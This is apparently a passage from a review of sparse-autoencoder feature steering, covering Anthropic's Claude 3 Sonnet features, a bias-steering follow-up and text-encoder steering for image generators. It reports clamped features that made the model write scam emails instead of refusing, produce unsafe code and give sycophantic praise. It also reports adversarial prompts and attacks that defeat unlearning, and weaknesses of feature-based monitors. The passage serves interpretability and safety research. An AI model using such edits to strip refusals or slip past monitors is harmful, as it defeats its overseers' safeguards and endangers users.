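In May 2024, a month after Conmy and Nanda's work on a five-year-old research model, Templeton and colleagues reported SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that their employer, Anthropic, was then offering to the public. Their previous SAE paper had studied a single-layer transformer, and they mainly wanted to know whether the method would still work on a model of commercial size. They used steering to check that the features had the effects their labels suggested, and say they were not trying to improve steering itself. The paper therefore gives individual examples of steered text rather than success rates like those Conmy and Nanda reported.

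### Three SAEs on the middle layer

Templeton and colleagues trained all three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They describe the location only as "the middle layer" because Anthropic keeps the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret.

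| SAE | Features | Dead features | Live features, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature counts as dead here if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the error term.

The larger SAEs divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the 1M SAE corresponds to two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. Even the largest SAE is far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. The chance reaches one half at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the 34M SAE, so a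 concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The model may still represent such a concept through a combination of broader features, but then there is no single feature to clamp.

### How a feature gets its label

To find a feature for a concept, Templeton and colleagues usually ran a short text through the model and looked at the features most active on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features respond to:

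- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

One text is not enough to tell these apart, so the researchers looked at the 20 texts in a large dataset on which each feature was most active. When features for punctuation or grammar made the interesting ones hard to find, they used several prompts about the concept and kept only features active on all of them. They often also excluded features active on contrasting prompts. These prompts only help to choose among directions the SAE has already learned, whereas activation addition builds a new direction by subtracting the activations of contrasting prompts.

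A label obtained this way needs two further checks. The first is specificity, or whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. The second is whether the feature influences the model's behaviour, and testing this requires steering.

For specificity, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, grade about 1,000 texts for each of four features. The rubric had four grades:

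| Grade | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the wider text, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |

The four features represent the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The last covers trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Claude 3 Opus judged text highly consistent with a feature's label where the feature was strongly active, and its grades fell as the activity weakened. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They chose these four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the grades provide little evidence about a typical feature.

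A highly specific feature can still miss many instances of its concept. For example, a feature that responded only to sunset photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge would pass the specificity test. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure misses, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages. The Golden Gate feature had the highest average activity of all features in each language.

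They also checked whether features simply duplicate neurons, which would make an SAE unnecessary. In a random sample of features from the 1M SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, and the best-matching neurons seemed to respond to different things than the features did. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is a remarkably high correlation. In its simulation with random data, even the best match among many neurons stayed below 0.02. Both observations can hold, because a neuron may correlate with a feature far more than chance would produce and still be a poor substitute for it. In a separate test by Templeton et al., 100 random features were easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

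### The exact procedure

Templeton and colleagues clamp features using the formula given earlier and leave the error term unchanged. They do this in every forward pass and at every token position, including the tokens of the user's question. They again express the clamping strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activity.

Templeton et al. typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation, because interesting results usually required going beyond the feature's normal range. They suspect this is because a concept in ordinary text activates several related features at once, while clamping raises only one. For example, if only one of the five features on the word "Bridge" is raised, it may need a much higher value to have the same effect as all five together. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat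 one token indefinitely.

Negative strengths need care because the SAE's training doesn't determine what they should mean. The encoder never produces a negative activity, so the lowest natural value is 0, which means the feature is absent. A strength of −5 pushes the activation well past that point in the opposite direction.

The Golden Gate feature is normally active on a few tokens and zero on the rest, but clamping sets it to the same high value on every token, including commas.

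### Four features at work

The researchers asked the model about its physical form with and without the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum activation. The unedited model replied that it had no physical form and was an AI model. The clamped model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. Anthropic gives both answers in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*.

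The question has nothing to do with bridges, so the feature would normally be inactive. The result is therefore a real test of the label, which the researchers had derived entirely from texts where the feature was active. A single sample is also stronger evidence than usual, because an unedited model would almost never give this answer by chance.

With the transit infrastructure feature clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise did not. This agrees with the feature's label but is weaker evidence, because bridges come up fairly often in ordinary text and the label is broad enough that a train or a tunnel would also have counted.

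Templeton et al. examined the code error feature more thoroughly. It is active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so it detects more than typos in code. They then tested its influence in three experiments, each using a short Python session that defines a function to add two numbers and calls it with 1 and 2.

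1. The code was correct, and the researchers clamped the feature to 3. The model produced an error message instead of the result. According to the message, Python could not add two integers, which is false.
2. The code contained the misspelled variable, and they clamped the feature to −5. The model printed 3, the result that the code would have given without the mistake.
3. They repeated the second experiment with one more input marker (the three arrows after which a Python user types) at the end of the prompt. The model wrote out the function again, this time without the mistake.

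The first two results are difficult to explain as general damage to the model. Damage might produce nonsense, but there is no obvious reason it would produce a well-formed error message when the clamping strength has one sign and the correct sum when it has the other. Templeton and colleagues describe the third result as sensitive to the details of the prompt. For the second, they don't report whether a strength of 0 would have been enough, so it is unclear whether the model ignored the mistake because the error signal was gone or because the edit pushed it towards an opposite concept, such as "this code runs".

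Their fourth example is a feature for addition. It is active on the name of a function that adds its inputs and inactive if the function multiplies them. It is also active on a function that only calls another function that adds, so it does more than detect plus signs. When the researchers clamped the feature to 5 and asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. The explanation makes the result more convincing than the number alone would, since a disturbed model could get a multiplication wrong in many ways.

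### Trained behaviour under clamping

Further examples concern behaviour that Anthropic's training had encouraged or discouraged.

| Feature | Strength | Request | Unedited answer | Answer with the feature clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Opinion on "Stop and smell the roses", which the user claims to have invented | Points out that the saying is old | Calls the user an unmatched genius |
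| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" | Uses both "she" and "he" | Uses only feminine pronouns and comments on the history of nursing |
| Unsafe code | 5 | A C program that copies a string | Reserves enough memory and releases it | Reserves one byte too few and never releases it |
| Scam emails | 10 | An email asking someone for money | Refuses | Writes an urgent request for $1,000,000 |
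| AI assistant | −2 | "Who are you?" | An AI created by Anthropic | A person who is there to help |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Forget a word | Claims to have forgotten it | Repeats the word and explains that it cannot forget |

In the last case, the researchers increased the feature's activation just before the model's final answer. They had found the feature by looking at which features were active at that point, and would not have thought to search for one related to internal conflict. They consider such discoveries an important advantage of SAEs.

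Training can still affect the output while a feature is clamped. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for writing it. They found this unnerving, but stress that it doesn't mean the model would say these things in normal operation.

For most of these examples, the paper shows one output with the edit and one without. It reports no success rates and no random-direction control. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much of the paper is a demonstration and how much shows typical results, and notes that its list of limitations omits concerns about selection. The examples show that clamping can change behaviour in line with a feature's label, but not how often it does so for a randomly chosen feature.

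### Setting features to zero

In other experiments, Templeton et al. avoided extreme values. They ablated a feature that was active on a prompt at a single token and measured the change in the logit difference between two possible next words. This measures what the feature contributes at its natural strength. The method is similar to the patching experiments from which steering developed.

Each ablation needs its own forward pass, so they often used a cheaper estimate first, which they call attribution. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation x, meaning the vector that tells how fast the logit difference changes as each number in x changes. The attribution of feature j is

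fⱼ(x) · (g · dⱼ)

The bracketed term is the change in the logit difference per unit of the feature, and fⱼ(x) is the number of units that ablation would remove. The estimate is exact only if the later layers respond linearly.

One prompt reads "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers ablated features and measured the effect on the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers. These are plausible steps toward the answer. As a control, the researchers asked instead for the team's biggest rival, the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little, as one would expect if they had helped to find the state capital.

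No one could have inferred any of this from activity alone. Averaged over the prompt, the Lakers feature is only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Just three of the ten most active features are among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and one about a person's mood, the correlation with the ablation effect was 0.12 for activity and about 0.81 for attribution. Templeton and colleagues admit that the basketball example is somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. But the low correlation for activity fits Conmy and Nanda's result with weddings, where they chose features that were active and sensibly labelled and got a poor steering vector.

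### Seven comparisons with contrast vectors

An appendix compares clamping with the older way of building a steering vector. For seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues took one or two positive example texts and matching negative ones, mostly the same texts they had used to find the feature. They built a contrast vector from the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text and added multiples of it while the model ran. They tuned the multiple by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output became nonsensical.

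The contrast vectors steered the model about as well as the features did for gender bias and agreement. Only the features steered it usefully for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine production.

The score of five wins and two draws makes SAEs look better than it should. The researchers selected seven concepts on which they had already steered successfully with a feature, which excluded any concept with a working contrast vector but a useless feature. They also computed the contrast vectors from only one or two examples, taken at a single token, whereas they trained the SAE on a huge dataset. Templeton and colleagues say that other methods may be as effective as features, or more so, with more examples, and that they "haven't rigorously evaluated our features against other steering methods".

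Templeton et al. think an SAE is valuable mainly because it supplies directions that nobody had to specify beforehand. Training it takes a large one-time effort, after which a new concept needs only a prompt or two. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction when he describes criticism from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. He says Casper wanted to know whether the technique beats the alternatives for practical purposes, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do.

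### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested paying the toll to drive across the bridge, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Willison (2024) reproduced a recipe in which melting chocolate mixes with salty ocean air and the cook finally pours it over the bridge.

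Anthropic emphasised in its announcement that it had neither told the model to play a bridge nor trained it further, and called the edit "precise, surgical". That fairly describes the intervention, which changed one feature out of millions. The effect on the text was much less precise, since the bridge turned up in replies to most questions whether or not it was relevant. The announcement does not mention the clamping strength or the sampling settings. Outsiders could not repeat the demonstration on Claude, but a later project built an open counterpart about the Eiffel Tower.

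### What a feature means when it is weakly active

The Golden Gate feature got its name from the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the name fits at very high activity but argues that it gives a false sense of security at lower levels. The essay estimates, by eye from the published graph, that less than 10% of the feature's activations fit the name. In the median case, Claude 3 Opus had graded the text as irrelevant to the bridge.

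Templeton and colleagues report the same decline in specificity and offer several possible reasons. A feature's activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept, as when the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried, because they expect very weak activations to mean little. Rounding these to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction, and the largest activations have the most influence on the model.

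A reader who replied to the essay made the last argument more concrete by suggesting that each activation count in proportion to its size. Suppose that 90% of a feature's activations average 0.05 of the maximum and are unrelated to its name, while the other 10% average 0.6 and fit it. The fitting ones then make up 0.06 / (0.045 + 0.06), or 57%, of the total activity. The reader still thought the weak activations matter, because removing them also affects the model's predictions, though less.

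The problem is more serious for monitoring than for steering. A monitor that shut a model down whenever the code-error feature was active would raise many false alarms, according to the essay, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through. In steering, the researcher chooses a strength at which the feature's name has been shown to fit, but the results don't support the name at lower levels. Clamping the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum shows only what the direction does at that strength. According to the essay, the researchers did not try a tenth of the maximum. At that level, the edit might produce a vague interest in San Francisco or no visible change.

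The essay also questions whether SAEs find the same concepts reliably. The paper's list of safety-relevant features includes 22 from the 1M SAE, and the essay could match only seven of them to a feature from the 34M SAE. A reply objects that the list was probably not meant to be exhaustive and that searching the full SAE would likely turn up more matches, so the count is weak evidence.

### Anthropic's follow-up on social bias

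In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a quantitative test of the same technique. Esin Durmus and colleagues took 29 features, mostly related to social bias and political views, from the 34M SAE. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions while varying the steering factor from −20 to 20.

The researchers measured ability with two benchmarks, MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They used a third benchmark, BBQ, to measure nine forms of social bias, and a set of model-written questions to measure opinions on abortion and immigration. They sampled ten answers to every question, which made the results somewhat noisy.

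The post refers to the 2024 paper for the details of the procedure but describes the edit as adding a constant along the feature's direction. The difference between adding a constant and clamping may matter more than usual when bias features are used in a bias test, because more tokens may already activate the feature.

Steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce accuracy on MMLU, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the limits were about the same for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar. If the factor has the same unit as in the earlier paper, several of the best-known examples lie outside this range, including the Golden Gate Bridge and the scam email at 10. Steering with the bridge feature therefore probably also made the model worse at answering exam questions, although nobody tested that feature.

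#### Intended and unintended effects

At values from −5 to 5, many features had the expected effect. Raising the pro-life feature across this range increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising the feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47. A feature for political neutrality moved the share from 32% to 50%, an even split.

Other effects were harder to predict. The feature for gender bias awareness raised the gender bias score by 10%. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers, and adds that a feature's label describes its topic but not the direction of its influence. The same feature raised the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. The pro-life feature increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs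 from native workers increased it by only 3.9.

Some of this spillover may come from correlations between opinions in the model's training text. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) repeated the political tests with written instructions instead of steering and also found spillover. Instructions to hold a particular view on abortion moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. An off-target effect therefore does not prove that a feature is mislabeled or that steering is unusually imprecise.

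The immigration feature did worse in the same comparison. Instructions about immigration moved the anti-immigration share from about 4% to 55%, so the model could change its answers on the subject, but the feature whose label matched the subject best had little influence on them. Durmus and colleagues ran only five instructions per topic and draw no general conclusion about which method is better.

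Raising either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. At a factor of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a feature need not correspond to its effect on the output. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses the later distinction between input and output features to test which kind reduces bias with less harm to general performance. It finds that selection methods have different effects depending on the demographic group.

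The safe range may not apply to other models either. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamped features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to make it refuse harmful requests. Steering also made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Refusals did not cause the lower scores, because the model never refused a benchmark question. Clamping to a lower value can limit the damage, but it also weakens the steering.

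#### What multiple-choice questions miss

All of the follow-up's quantitative results come from questions with fixed answers, which do not measure generated text. A model could keep choosing the right option at a steering strength that makes its longer answers repetitive or irrelevant. A change in the options it selects also doesn't show how its views would appear in an essay or a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests capture only narrow aspects of performance and suggests having people compare the answers of steered models instead.

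Durmus and colleagues publish steered text for only one prompt, the sentence about the nurse. Without steering, the model offers several sentences with "she" and "he". At a factor of 5, it writes one sentence with "she" and adds a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it opens with a greeting, talks about the shortage of men in elementary teaching, and no longer mentions the nurse. These results agree with the limits found on MMLU, but they cover one prompt and one feature, and there are no published completions between 5 and 12.

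## Kim and Ghadiyaram: steering image generation through the text encoder

*Concept Steerers*, by Dahye Kim and Deepti Ghadiyaram, is the third precedent that Takahashi and colleagues cite. It steers an image generator by editing the activations of the text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. Although the output is a picture, the study is relevant to steering text because Kim and Ghadiyaram measured the quality of the generated images and let the user choose a concept by describing it in words.

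### From a prompt to a picture

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts, a text encoder and a denoiser. The text encoder is a transformer that turns the prompt into one vector per token, which together form the prompt embedding. The denoiser starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps, for example 50. At each step, it takes the current noisy picture, the step number and the prompt embedding, predicts the noise, and removes some of it (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*). The same embedding therefore influences every step.

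Kim and Ghadiyaram edited the text encoder and left the denoiser unchanged because users can name a concept in ordinary words, and because many image generators share a few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several generators. Tian and colleagues, who made the same choice, also worried that even a minor change to the denoiser could have unexpected results after dozens of steps.

### An SAE that keeps only the largest latents

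Templeton and colleagues kept most features inactive by penalising their total activity during training. A k-sparse autoencoder, or k-SAE, sets a hard limit instead. On each token, it keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero, a rule that Takahashi and colleagues later built into a language model itself. Papers on k-SAEs usually call these activities latents. In matrix notation, the latents z and the reconstruction x̂ are

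z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b_pre is a constant vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. If k is 2 and the ReLU step gives (0.9, 0, 2.1, 0.4, 1.3), the latents are (0, 0, 2.1, 0, 1.3).

The hard limit makes dead latents a problem. A latent that never ranks among the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no way to improve it. Kim and Ghadiyaram add an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a task of their own:

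loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the error left by the main reconstruction, and ê is a reconstruction of that error from 256 dead latents alone. The weight α is 1/32. The extra term trains dead latents to capture whatever the live ones miss.

To remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the k-SAE on the residual stream after layer 10 of the 12-layer text encoder. They set k to 32 and used 3,072 latents, four times the 768 dimensions of the activations.

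### Steering with an encoded description

The steering rule is

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

1. The user describes the concept C in words, for example "minimalist".
2. The text encoder processes the description and gives the activations x_C.
3. The SAE's encoder, ENC, turns x_C into latents.
4. The decoder matrix turns the latents, multiplied by the strength λ, back into activations.
5. The software adds the result to the activations x of the user's prompt and generates the picture from the edited version.

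A positive λ adds the concept and a negative one subtracts it. Suppose the description gives one latent an activity of 2, another 1, and all others zero. With λ = −0.5, the edit subtracts 1 times the first latent's direction and 0.5 times the second's. The description, like the prompt, has one vector per token, so the addition pairs the two texts position by position, much as activation addition does.

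This method doesn't require anyone to inspect features or trust their labels, the step at which Conmy and Nanda's wedding vector failed. A concept also doesn't need its own feature, since several broader ones can represent it together. However, the user doesn't learn which features produced the effect and can't leave out the unwanted ones. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, but they steer one chosen feature at a time. Tian and colleagues use several features but filter them first. They point out that "nudity" and "person" share features related to the human body, so they list the strongest features of the unwanted concept and remove any that a set of harmless concepts also activates. They then reduce the activations of the remaining features wherever these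 occur in the prompt.

Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off the k-SAE's TopK step when they steer, because they found that it discards information needed to remove the concept and keep the picture intact. Any number of the 3,072 latents can then contribute, so their blend of features is less sparse than the name k-SAE suggests. This makes it harder to accept their description of the method as isolating single, interpretable concepts.

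It also raises the question of what the SAE contributes, since one could add the description's activations x_C directly. By definition,

x_C = W_dec · ENC(x_C) + b_pre + error

so the SAE only removes the constant and the reconstruction error from x_C. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried adding x_C whole, without the constant, and without the error. According to them, each variant removed the concept less completely or damaged the picture. Their evidence is a set of example images with no success rates, so the size of the SAE's contribution remains unknown.

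### Removing unsafe content

The main test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Kim and Ghadiyaram described nudity with a short list of words, set λ to −0.5, and counted the pictures flagged by an automatic detector. They also tested four sets of adversarial prompts with λ = −0.7. These prompts are often nonsensical but still lead a model to produce unsafe pictures.

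The table includes two of the methods Kim and Ghadiyaram compared with their own. TraSCE, the best earlier method that doesn't change the model's weights, redirects the denoising steps, while MACE changes the weights. The first six rows give the percentage of flagged pictures, and the last two measure quality on ordinary prompts.

| Test | Unedited model | Concept Steerers | TraSCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
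| I2P | 17.8 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.51 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.10 | 7.02 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.70 | 6.00 | 16.60 | 0.50 |
| P4D | 98.70 | 1.99 | 3.97 | 2.72 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.70 | 2.11 | 0.70 | 2.82 |
| Average of the four adversarial sets | 87.05 | 4.28 | 5.75 | 1.68 |
| FID (lower is better) | 16.71 | 18.67 | 17.41 | 16.80 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 31.3 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 28.7 |

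The effect is very large even after correcting small errors in the paper. The four figures for the unedited model actually average 88.05, and the text gives the lead over TraSCE as 1.23 points, although the table implies 1.47.

The ranking is less secure. On I2P, the difference between 0.36% and 0.45% is about four pictures. Concept Steerers' lead on the adversarial average comes entirely from MMA-Diffusion. Without that set, TraSCE averages 2.1% and Concept Steerers 3.7%. Steering through the text encoder is much faster than TraSCE, though, taking 3.16 seconds per picture instead of 15.62. The unedited model takes 3.02 seconds.

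The I2P figure also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and chose its layer, its size and the steering strength by the flagged rate on the same prompts. The choice of layer mattered most, with flagged rates ranging from 0.36% to 3.85% across layers. The adversarial sets are a fairer test because the SAE had not seen them, but nobody had designed those prompts to defeat this particular method. A tailored attack can do much more damage. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) attacked SAeUron, which removes concepts by steering SAE features inside the denoiser. The attack reduced the share of pictures in which the unwanted object was unrecognisable from 84% to 34%.

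Violence was harder to remove than nudity. When steering used the description "violence, blood" at the best layer, the detector still flagged about 44% of the pictures from another set of 750 adversarial prompts.

### What FID and CLIP scores measure

To measure how much steering damages ordinary images, Kim and Ghadiyaram subtracted the nudity description while the model generated 10,000 images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The subtraction is the same for every prompt, whether it is unsafe or describes sheep in a field, so any damage should show up in these images.

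FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and a bell-shaped distribution summarises the vectors of each set by their averages and their spread. FID is the distance between the two distributions. If there were only one feature, with mean m and standard deviation s, it would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

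Two sets with means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 would have an FID of 9 + 4 = 13. A low FID means the generated pictures resemble the reference set as a group, but FID doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt.

The CLIP score measures that second point. CLIP is a pair of encoders that place texts and images in a shared vector space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the picture's vector, usually multiplied by 100.

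Steering modestly worsened both measures, raising FID from 16.71 to 18.67 and lowering the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.8. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. MACE, for example, has nearly the same FID as the unedited model but the lowest CLIP score in the table, so its pictures look natural but follow the prompts less closely.

CLIP scores and FIDs are comparable across papers only if the whole set-up is the same. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a CLIP score of 26.63 on COCO for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some papers also use a different reference set for FID. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) and *MidSteer* (2026) compare steered pictures with the unedited model's pictures, so their FID measures how much the edit changed the pictures, not how realistic they are.

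Kim and Ghadiyaram also asked 22 volunteers to compare 50 harmless pictures from the unedited model with steered versions. The volunteers preferred the steered picture in 44.7% of cases and the unedited one in 44.9%, and chose neither in the rest. This suggests that the loss of quality is small at the strength used.

### Photographic styles and object attributes

For photographic styles, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a larger k-SAE, with 49,152 latents, on layer 11 of the same text encoder. They used ChatGPT to generate about 4,000 training prompts covering 40 styles. Adding the description "minimalist" to a prompt for a geodesic landscape simplified the picture, and subtracting it produced a crowded, maximalist one. Adding "zoomin, magnify" enlarged the scene, while subtracting it zoomed out and blurred the picture.

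They also steered SDXL-Turbo, a faster image generator, using SAEs trained only on the I2P prompts. The description "winter" removed the leaves from a tree, "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a view of its whole body, and "a blue car" recoloured a car. I2P prompts contain words for seasons and camera angles, which may be why an SAE trained on them could represent these concepts. At high strengths the edit also changed unrelated details, such as the design of a bench beside the tree.

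All of these results are example images. They show that a description can add a concept as well as remove one, but the paper gives no success rate or quality score for adding concepts.

### Finding features inside the denoiser

Later researchers have mostly moved from the text encoder to the denoiser. Jiang and colleagues argue that edits to the text break only the link between a word and a concept. The denoiser can still draw the concept if an adversarial prompt evokes it another way, and anyone who has the weights can leave the edit out. They use SAE features to locate the concept in the denoiser and then fine-tune the weights. This makes the removal permanent, but it is no longer steering.

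An SAE inside the denoiser reads activations for image patches, so it cannot encode a text description directly. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead match descriptions to features through example images. For each feature, they collect the 64 patches that activate it most and average their vectors in a space shared by text and images, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. A query such as "red dress" then retrieves the feature with the closest average. To keep "dress" from dominating the match, they can first subtract the vector for "dress" from the query's vector. They add the retrieved feature's direction at every denoising step, only in the region of the dress.

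Xu and colleagues score the change inside the region and the damage outside it separately. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain inside but nearly doubled the damage outside. Across 1,000 test cases, a single feature achieved up to 86% of the gain from a vector computed from a picture that already had the desired change. That figure uses the best strength for each case, which a user would not know in advance.

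Baker tested 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo and found that how well features remove a concept is an unreliable guide to how well they insert it. With strengths tuned for removal, SAeUron's features removed the object from 94% of pictures, compared with 83% for Baker's own method. Baker then reversed the sign to insert objects, and scored each method by dividing the change in a classifier's output for the wanted object by the average change for the others. His method scored slightly higher, 2.64 against 2.48.

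Cassano and colleagues question whether the features are suitable for steering. They tested four SAEs in denoisers and found that the features located objects accurately, but that pushing them to negative values often took activations outside their normal range. An automatic judge found visible artefacts in 43% to 61% of the steered pictures, compared with 1% or 2% of the unedited ones. They then used the features only to find the patches that contained the object, and overwrote the activations there with activations from other patches of the same picture. This reduced the share of pictures with artefacts to between 8% and 22.5%. The method is close to activation patching in the strict sense, except that it copies activations from elsewhere in the same run.

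These artefact rates don't apply directly to Kim and Ghadiyaram's edit, which acts on a different network and fared well with human viewers.

### From pictures to text

Researchers can also evaluate steered language models by pairing a measure of the steering's effect with a measure of quality on ordinary prompts. For example, a researcher who steers a model towards bridges can count the replies that mention one, then check how well the model handles unrelated requests. *MidSteer* uses FID and CLIP scores for images and, for text, an automatic measure of how similar the steered answers are to the unsteered ones.

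A language model's SAE can also encode a description, since it can process any text. It is less clear whether the decoded result steers well, because Conmy and Nanda's reconstructed wedding vector had mixed results. Zhao, Wu and colleagues had more success in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They amplified the latents that best separated positive from negative examples, which raised success rates by 4% to 16%, but their method needs labelled examples rather than just a description. Kim and Ghadiyaram's measured successes also all involve removing a concept, whereas making a model talk about weddings or the Golden Gate Bridge requires inserting one.

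The largest difference from steering a language model is how often the edit acts. Kim and Ghadiyaram edit the prompt embedding once, and the unfinished picture never passes back through the text encoder. A reimplementation of *Concept Steerers* for the eval-learn software package applies the direction during each denoising step, but even there the direction depends only on the description. A language model's output becomes part of its input, so the edit acts again at every new token, on activations that already reflect the steered text. A small effect can therefore build up over a passage, and one incoherent phrase can lead to more. A strength that is safe for a prompt embedding may be too high for a long reply.

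## Takahashi et al.: raising a single neuron in a TopK language model

Conmy and Nanda, Templeton and colleagues, and Kim and Ghadiyaram trained an SAE on the activations of a model that was already trained. Takahashi and colleagues instead trained language models whose own activations are sparse, then steered them by adding a number to a single neuron. They wanted to remove an ambiguity in SAE research. When a search for a Golden Gate Bridge feature fails, the SAE may have missed the concept, or the model may never have learned to represent it separately. SAEs that start from different random weights also learn different features, even when trained on the same activations.

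### Sparse layers in place of an SAE

The models follow the design of Llama, a widely used family of open language models, but every layer except the last two, which stay dense, ends with the TopK step of k-sparse autoencoders. The step acts on the layer's output vector for each token, with k set to 64. In the widest models in the main experiments, which have 2,048 entries per vector, about 3% of the entries in a sparse layer are therefore active on any token. Takahashi and colleagues call each entry a neuron, so "neuron" here means one dimension of the residual stream, not a unit inside an MLP.

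Such a neuron can be used like an SAE feature. It is active on few tokens, and there is no reconstruction, so there is no error term to preserve.

Training starts with dense layers and makes them sparse gradually, according to

y = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·TopK(x)

where x is the layer's output vector, f is a simple function such as ReLU, and α falls from 1 to 0 during the first fifth of training. Takahashi and colleagues report that this greatly improved convergence.

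The design leaves much less room for separate concepts than an SAE does. In the main experiments, a layer has at most 2,048 neurons, while Conmy and Nanda's SAE had 64 times as many features. A concept that shares its neurons with other concepts has no single neuron to raise.

### The cost of sparsity

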